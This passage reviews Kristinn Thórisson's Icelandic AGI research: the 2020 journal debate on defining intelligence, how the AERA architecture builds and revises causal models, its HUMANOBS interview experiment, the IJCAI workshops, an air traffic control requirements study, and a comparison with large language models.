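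A definition of this kind sets a goal but doesn't provide a method for reaching it. It is also in tension with Wang's own principle, because a system with finite memory cannot keep everything, and NARS deliberately discards items to make room. Cumulative learning must therefore allow some forgetting, but it is hard for a system to choose what to forget when it cannot know its future tasks.

Wang and Thórisson wrote the most recent joint publication, from 2025, without other co-authors. In it they propose a way of representing knowledge that centres on concepts and is meant to bridge symbolic AI, which uses explicit statements, and subsymbolic AI, which uses numerical patterns in systems such as neural networks.

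### The 2020 issue on defining intelligence

In August 2019, JAGI published *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019), which set four criteria for a good working definition: it should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. Wang argued for defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", which is also the principle behind NARS.

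Thórisson, Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis then edited an issue of commentaries, published in March 2020. The contributors named in Monett, Lewis and colleagues (2020), *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"*, include Richard Sutton, François Chollet, Soar co-creator John Laird and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The issue attracted prominent researchers from well outside the Icelandic group's circle. It is less clear evidence of Thórisson's independent standing, because the commentaries addressed an article by a close collaborator who is also the journal's editor-in-chief. His two guest editorships also do not establish that he has a seat on JAGI's permanent editorial board.

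Several commentators disagreed with Wang about what the definition should cover. Rapaport objected in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2020) that Wang had defined intelligence but not AI as a field of research. Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin suggested in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that success at tasks should count for somewhat more, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argued for a wider definition in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020).

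Thórisson was far more favourable. In his commentary, *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020), he called Wang's definition the most important yet proposed. He valued it for singling out the ability to work out something new when time and information are short. He connected this ability with generating new programs, the subject of the 2012 special issue. Ordinary software lacks it and so does not count as intelligent under this definition, however impressive its results.

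Thórisson's one complaint was about the word "adaptation". Sand adapts to the shape of a bucket, and species adapt by natural selection, but neither can take on an arbitrary goal. A person can wash the dishes without breaking any, or before noon. People can also invent such conditions themselves, such as marking student assignments in the morning to keep the afternoon free for writing. He therefore proposed "discretionarily constrained adaptation under insufficient knowledge and resources", where either the agent or someone else may set the constraints.

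The amendment excludes sand and evolution, but it makes the definition longer and harder to understand, so it does worse on Wang's criterion of simplicity. Thórisson disagreed with that criterion, at least for a young field. He thought a working definition should direct researchers' attention to the key aspects of something they do not yet understand, and that a very short one risks leaving out an essential part. Wang answered the commentators in a fourteen-page response in the same issue.

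## AERA, the work with IDSIA, and the workshops on general architectures

AERA is the Icelandic group's main attempt to build a system that meets Thórisson's definition of intelligence by working out new behaviour when time and information are limited. It is also the main product of the group's collaboration with IDSIA.

### Constructivist AI and the seed

Thórisson calls ordinary software development "constructionist" because people design each part and put the parts together by hand. He doubts that this method can produce a mind. Thórisson (2009) argued that dividing such a densely connected system into separate pieces ignores important connections. In his constructivist alternative, programmers write only a seed, and the system builds the rest of its structure from experience.

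*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) gives the fullest account of how AERA does this. "Autocatalytic" in AERA's name means that the system's normal operation produces new parts of the system. "Endogenous" means that its behaviour comes from its own goals and processes, so outsiders can instruct it but not control it directly. "Reflective" means that it records its own operation in a form it can reason about.

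The seed contains a few top-level goals, called drives, and some initial knowledge. A drive such as "keep operating successfully" is too vague for a machine to observe, so the programmer adds a rule that links it to something observable, such as a reward from the owner. The designers also prevent the system from changing how its drives are managed, so it cannot rewrite the constraints they have set. Thórisson holds that such a system could learn about any phenomenon only if the seed refers to things the system can observe from the start and each new phenomenon overlaps with something it already knows.

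### How AERA predicts, plans and revises

AERA's knowledge consists of facts and models. A fact has a likelihood between 0 and 1 and a time interval during which the system takes it to hold. A model links a left-hand pattern to a right-hand pattern, which roughly correspond to a cause and an effect. Equations called guards calculate the values in one pattern from those in the other.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, take a gripper that slides along a rail. The left-hand pattern is a gripper at position *p* that receives a command to move by *d*. The right-hand pattern is the gripper at position *p*′. One guard is *p*′ = *p* + *d*, and another puts the result two seconds after the command. AERA can use this model in both directions:

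- To predict, it works from left to right. If the gripper is at 20 cm and receives a command to move 15 cm at second 10, the model predicts a position of 20 + 15 = 35 cm at second 12.
- To plan, it works from right to left. If the gripper is now at 35 cm and the goal is 60 cm at second 30, the model yields a subgoal, which is to issue a command to move 60 − 35 = 25 cm at second 28.

One model's output can match another model's pattern, so AERA can chain models into longer predictions and plans. Before it commits to a subgoal, it simulates the consequences and checks for conflicts with more important goals.

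AERA rates each model by its record. If a model has made *e* predictions and *e*⁺ of them were correct, its reliability is *e*⁺/(*e* + 1). After nine correct predictions out of nine, the gripper model has a reliability of 9/10 = 0.9. If the tenth fails, this falls to 9/11, or about 0.82. The formula is the product of frequency and confidence (with *k* = 1), which NARS keeps as separate numbers. A single number is convenient for ranking models, but it doesn't distinguish a model that was right once in one attempt from one that was right 50 times in 99, since both score 0.5.

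When a prediction fails, AERA also searches the inputs it received beforehand for an explanation. If the gripper was holding a heavy block when it fell short, for example, AERA can add a second model, which predicts that the first will fail when the gripper holds such a block. This can stop AERA from using the first model in that situation. If a model's reliability drops below a threshold, AERA stops acting on it but continues to test its predictions. AERA resumes using the model if its reliability improves and deletes it if its reliability falls much further.

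AERA generalises by comparing cases. In an example from Nivel and colleagues, its task is to learn which buses go to Reykjavik University. Two yellow buses on line 19, with different number plates, both go there, so AERA forms a rule that keeps the colour and line number but allows any plate. Yellow buses on lines 14 and 15 then turn out not to go there, which shows that colour alone is not enough to identify the right bus.

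AERA cannot follow up every match between an input and a model, so it ranks them. The urgency of an input is 1 − *h*/(*h*ₘₐₓ + *U*), where *h* is the time left before its deadline, *h*ₘₐₓ is the longest time left for any input and *U* is a positive constant. If a prediction is due in 2 seconds, the most distant deadline is 9 seconds away and *U* is 1, the urgency is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. AERA multiplies the urgency by the prediction's likelihood and by a measure of how useful the model is for current goals. The likelihood of a chain is the product of its models' reliabilities, so a chain of three models with reliability 0.9 has a likelihood of about 0.73. This ranking is AERA's attention mechanism, and it determines what the system has time to learn.

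Thórisson presents knowledge of causes as an advantage over neural networks, but AERA's initial method of finding causes is crude. It treats earlier events as possible causes of later ones, then discards models whose predictions fail. This works badly when two events share a hidden cause. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, so a system that only observes would have no reason to drop a model in which the barometer causes the storm. It could find the error by pushing the needle down and observing that no storm followed. Nivel and colleagues acknowledged that AERA had difficulty with hidden causes and did not yet devise its own experiments.

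### HUMANOBS and the interview experiment

The European Union funded this work through HUMANOBS, a project on humanoids that learn social and communicative skills by observation, and Rannís also gave grants. The 2013 report had thirteen authors, who came from Reykjavik University, IDSIA, the University of Palermo, the Technical University of Madrid, Italy's National Research Council and the University of Iceland. Only Thórisson listed IIIM as an affiliation, and he listed CADIA first. IIIM can therefore claim only part of the credit for AERA, which the Icelandic group developed with its partners.

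The team tested AERA by having it watch two people in a simulated video conference and then take the place of either one. Each person appeared on the other's screen as an animated figure, with a table of objects between them. Sensors tracked their movements, and software recognised their words and the pitch and timing of their speech.

In the first experiment, one person told the other to pick up coloured cubes and spheres and put them elsewhere. The seed included commands for moving a hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing, with models of what these commands do. It also had a few goals, and categories for the input, such as an object's colour and a person's role. One goal was to please the interviewer, which the programmers defined as getting a "thank you" or a new question.

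The second experiment was a real interview about recycling. The interviewer asked about six objects, including a glass bottle, an aluminium can and a newspaper. The speakers could use 100 words. The team gave the system no grammar or list of sentences, but added models to the seed that rewarded the interviewer for getting the other person to talk, and the interviewee for talking.

| | Moving objects | Recycling interview |
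|---|---|---|
| Observation time | about 2.5 minutes | about 20 hours |
| Turns observed | about 17 | about 8,000 |
| Errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

The system learned to take turns, to point at the right moment and to use "it" for an object already mentioned. It also coped with at least one new situation. It had seen an interviewer interrupt when time was running out. When the system was the interviewer and the interviewee deliberately gave long answers early on, it interrupted because it predicted that the interview would overrun.

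The team also looked for recurring sequences of actions with similar timing. One pattern of 49 events appeared in all three conditions: two people together, the system as interviewer, and the system as interviewee. This is good evidence that the system reproduced the rhythm of the conversation. People still showed somewhat more complex patterns with each other than with the system, which had a smaller repertoire.

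This was an impressive result for 2013, but it is narrower than "zero errors" suggests. The system learned by watching two of its own developers and was then tested with one of them. The team judged the videos itself and did not run a rival learning method on the same task. The test questions came from the same small domain as the training questions, so correct answers about recycling do not show that the system understood recycling. The observation time also raises doubts about scaling, since it grew 480-fold between the experiments while the vocabulary grew from about a dozen words to 100. Nivel and colleagues attributed the longer observation time to the many ways of combining words, and wrote that it was too early to claim that AERA would scale.

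### IDSIA and safe self-improvement

Bas Steunebrink and Jürgen Schmidhuber were IDSIA's two authors on the 2013 report. It does not list each author's contribution, but Schmidhuber's earlier ideas are prominent in it. He had proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Nobody had built one, and the report argued that the search for such proofs would probably take too much computation and that the programmer would need enormous foresight to make it feasible.

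AERA relies on experience instead of proof when it changes itself. It adds and removes very small models, and a new model usually starts with a lower reliability than established ones, so it has little influence until it has proved useful. Nivel and colleagues concluded that AERA, unlike the Gödel machine, needs no protection against destructive rewriting. That conclusion is too strong for dangerous settings. Gradual change makes sudden collapse less likely, but AERA removes a bad model only after its predictions have failed, and a single failure can cause serious harm. Simulating consequences helps only if the system already has a model that predicts the harm.

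In their prizewinning 2013 paper on resource-bounded machines, Steunebrink, Schmidhuber and three colleagues addressed another weakness. A system that learns only when surprised learns little where nothing surprising happens. They argued that a machine with limited knowledge and few inputs therefore has a reason to be curious and seek information that will improve its models. The interview system had no such curiosity. The team had tried "motor babbling", in which a machine makes exploratory movements as an infant does, but left it out of the experiment because the programmers had to supply the goals by hand.

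Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber returned to the subject in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, an AGI-16 paper listed among OpenAERA's publications. Thórisson later cited it for the view that a system needs a model of itself before it can repeatedly improve itself. He and Bieger also cited it for the safety principle that a system in unfamiliar conditions should at worst lose performance gradually instead of failing all at once. This is a sensible design goal, but a system that meets it can still pursue a harmful aim.

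### The workshops of 2016 to 2018

The group took these questions to a wider audience at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main general conferences. Three relevant workshops took place in Melbourne on consecutive days in August 2017. The first, AGI-17's *AGI17UUW* (2017), was about what it means for a machine to understand something. The IJCAI (2017) schedule lists the Workshop on Architectures for Generality and Autonomy on 19 August and a workshop on evaluating general-purpose AI on 20 August.

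The schedule does not name the organisers of the architectures workshop, so Thórisson's only certain role there is as the author of a paper. EGPAI (2017) lists him as one of five organisers of the evaluation workshop, which had begun in 2016, alongside José Hernández-Orallo of the Technical University of Valencia. Wang, Steunebrink, Bieger and three researchers from Facebook's AI laboratory were on the programme committee. The organisers wanted ways to test a system on tasks that nobody had specified before its release. They also asked whether there could be a general theory of tasks, which the Icelandic group had been calling for at the AGI conferences.

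The two subjects depend on each other, since a designer who claims that an architecture is general needs a way to show it. In 2018 the organisers merged both workshops with a new one on emergence and autonomy. The combined workshop, AEGAP (2018), had seventeen organisers, including Thórisson, Wang, Bieger, six researchers from Japan and two from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It took place in Stockholm on 15 July, according to IJCAI (2018). AEGAP (2019) is a call for papers for a second meeting in Macao. IIIM's director helped to run these workshops, but they were a shared international effort rather than IIIM's own.

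Thórisson later moved some of this work to a series of workshops on self-supervised learning, which began in 2020. He edited papers for the third workshop, in 2022. There, Thórisson and Minsky proposed ten "axioms of intelligence" in *The Future of AI Research* (2022), which they expected others to revise.

### The case against building minds by hand

In Melbourne, Thórisson set out why he thought the usual methods of software development could not produce general intelligence. His argument has five main steps:

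1. A generally intelligent system must handle tasks and surroundings that its designers did not foresee.
2. In ordinary development, people analyse a task, choose the inputs and write the rules. The designers, not the system, decide what the data mean.
3. Such a system cannot work out which features of a new situation matter, so its engineers have to redesign it whenever conditions change too much.
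4. Building for one task does not solve this, because many different designs can perform any single task and few of them are general. A chess program need not contain anything useful for backgammon.
5. A general system must therefore learn continually and improve its own ways of learning, which requires it to inspect and reprogram itself. Developers should create the conditions for such growth, as a gardener does, instead of assembling the finished system.

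The first step is close to a definition of generality, and the fourth was a fair criticism of much AI research. Thórisson allowed that a single-task design might generalise by luck, but thought this very unlikely. The argument is weakest in moving from the third step to the fifth. Like the 2012 argument for self-programming, it does not rule out that a fixed learning method, designed by hand, could acquire the knowledge from data.

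Thórisson rejected neural networks. In his view, each could learn only one task, with inputs the designer had chosen, and engineers had to switch off its learning before release because the network would otherwise change unpredictably. This was a reasonable description of most networks in 2017.

### A test case from air traffic control

At the Stockholm workshop, Bieger and Thórisson (2018) made the argument more concrete in *Requirements for General Intelligence* by asking what an AI system would need to help air traffic controllers manage arriving aircraft. Their funders included IIIM and Isavia, the company that runs Iceland's airports.

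Air traffic controllers must avoid every crash, so they will not hand their work to a new system all at once. The system has to take over one small task at a time, and people must be able to switch each task off. The rules can change daily. If the minimum distance between aircraft changes, a controller should be able to tell the system once and have it comply almost immediately. The system must also cope with a changing number of aircraft, recognise when it cannot handle a situation, and give reasons that people can understand.

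Bieger and Thórisson turned this into 19 requirements and scored eight approaches against them. AERA and NARS each met 18 and partly met the other, that people can trace how the system reaches its decisions. Deep neural networks failed nearly all of them. The requirements are useful because they come from a real job. The scores are much weaker evidence, because Thórisson was scoring his own system and he and Bieger judged the designs on paper, without running any of them on air traffic. They also admitted that AERA was poorly documented, highly complex and difficult to use. For NARS, they estimated that a graduate student would need about a year, with expert help, to produce a suitable version.

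### The comparison with large trained models

Several of these criticisms no longer apply to large neural networks. By late 2026 a single model could write software, prove difficult theorems and discuss almost any subject, so networks were no longer limited to learning one task. Bieger and Thórisson had considered it "out of the question" for a deep network to learn something from one example while in use. A current language model can follow a new rule, such as a new minimum distance between aircraft, after reading it once, although this does not change the network's parameters.

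These models also fit the gap in Thórisson's argument, because people design the network and the training method but training produces nearly all of the knowledge. His fourth step holds up better. A narrow design cannot predict text well because the text covers so many subjects, even though prediction looks like a single task. The success of language models therefore fits his view that varied demands push a system towards generality, but it counts against his view of how to build a general system.

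Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel wrote *The Holon System* (2022) after AERA's main developers had moved on to other work. They preferred to define general intelligence by practical usefulness, as "work on command", and rejected both the idea that language models had made AGI imminent and the idea that general intelligence is impossible.

By that standard, current models may still fall short in some kinds of work. They can stop at a first attempt or fail to detect that their work is poor. Thórisson hoped a reflective architecture would solve this kind of problem.

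But a weakness in one approach is not evidence for another. Large models now handle a far wider range of tasks than AERA did in its interview experiment. AERA's small, readable models may still have an advantage where people need to check each step of a decision. To show that this advantage outweighs the difference in ability, AERA's developers would have to test it against a large model on the same demanding task, such as the air traffic control problem Bieger and Thórisson described.
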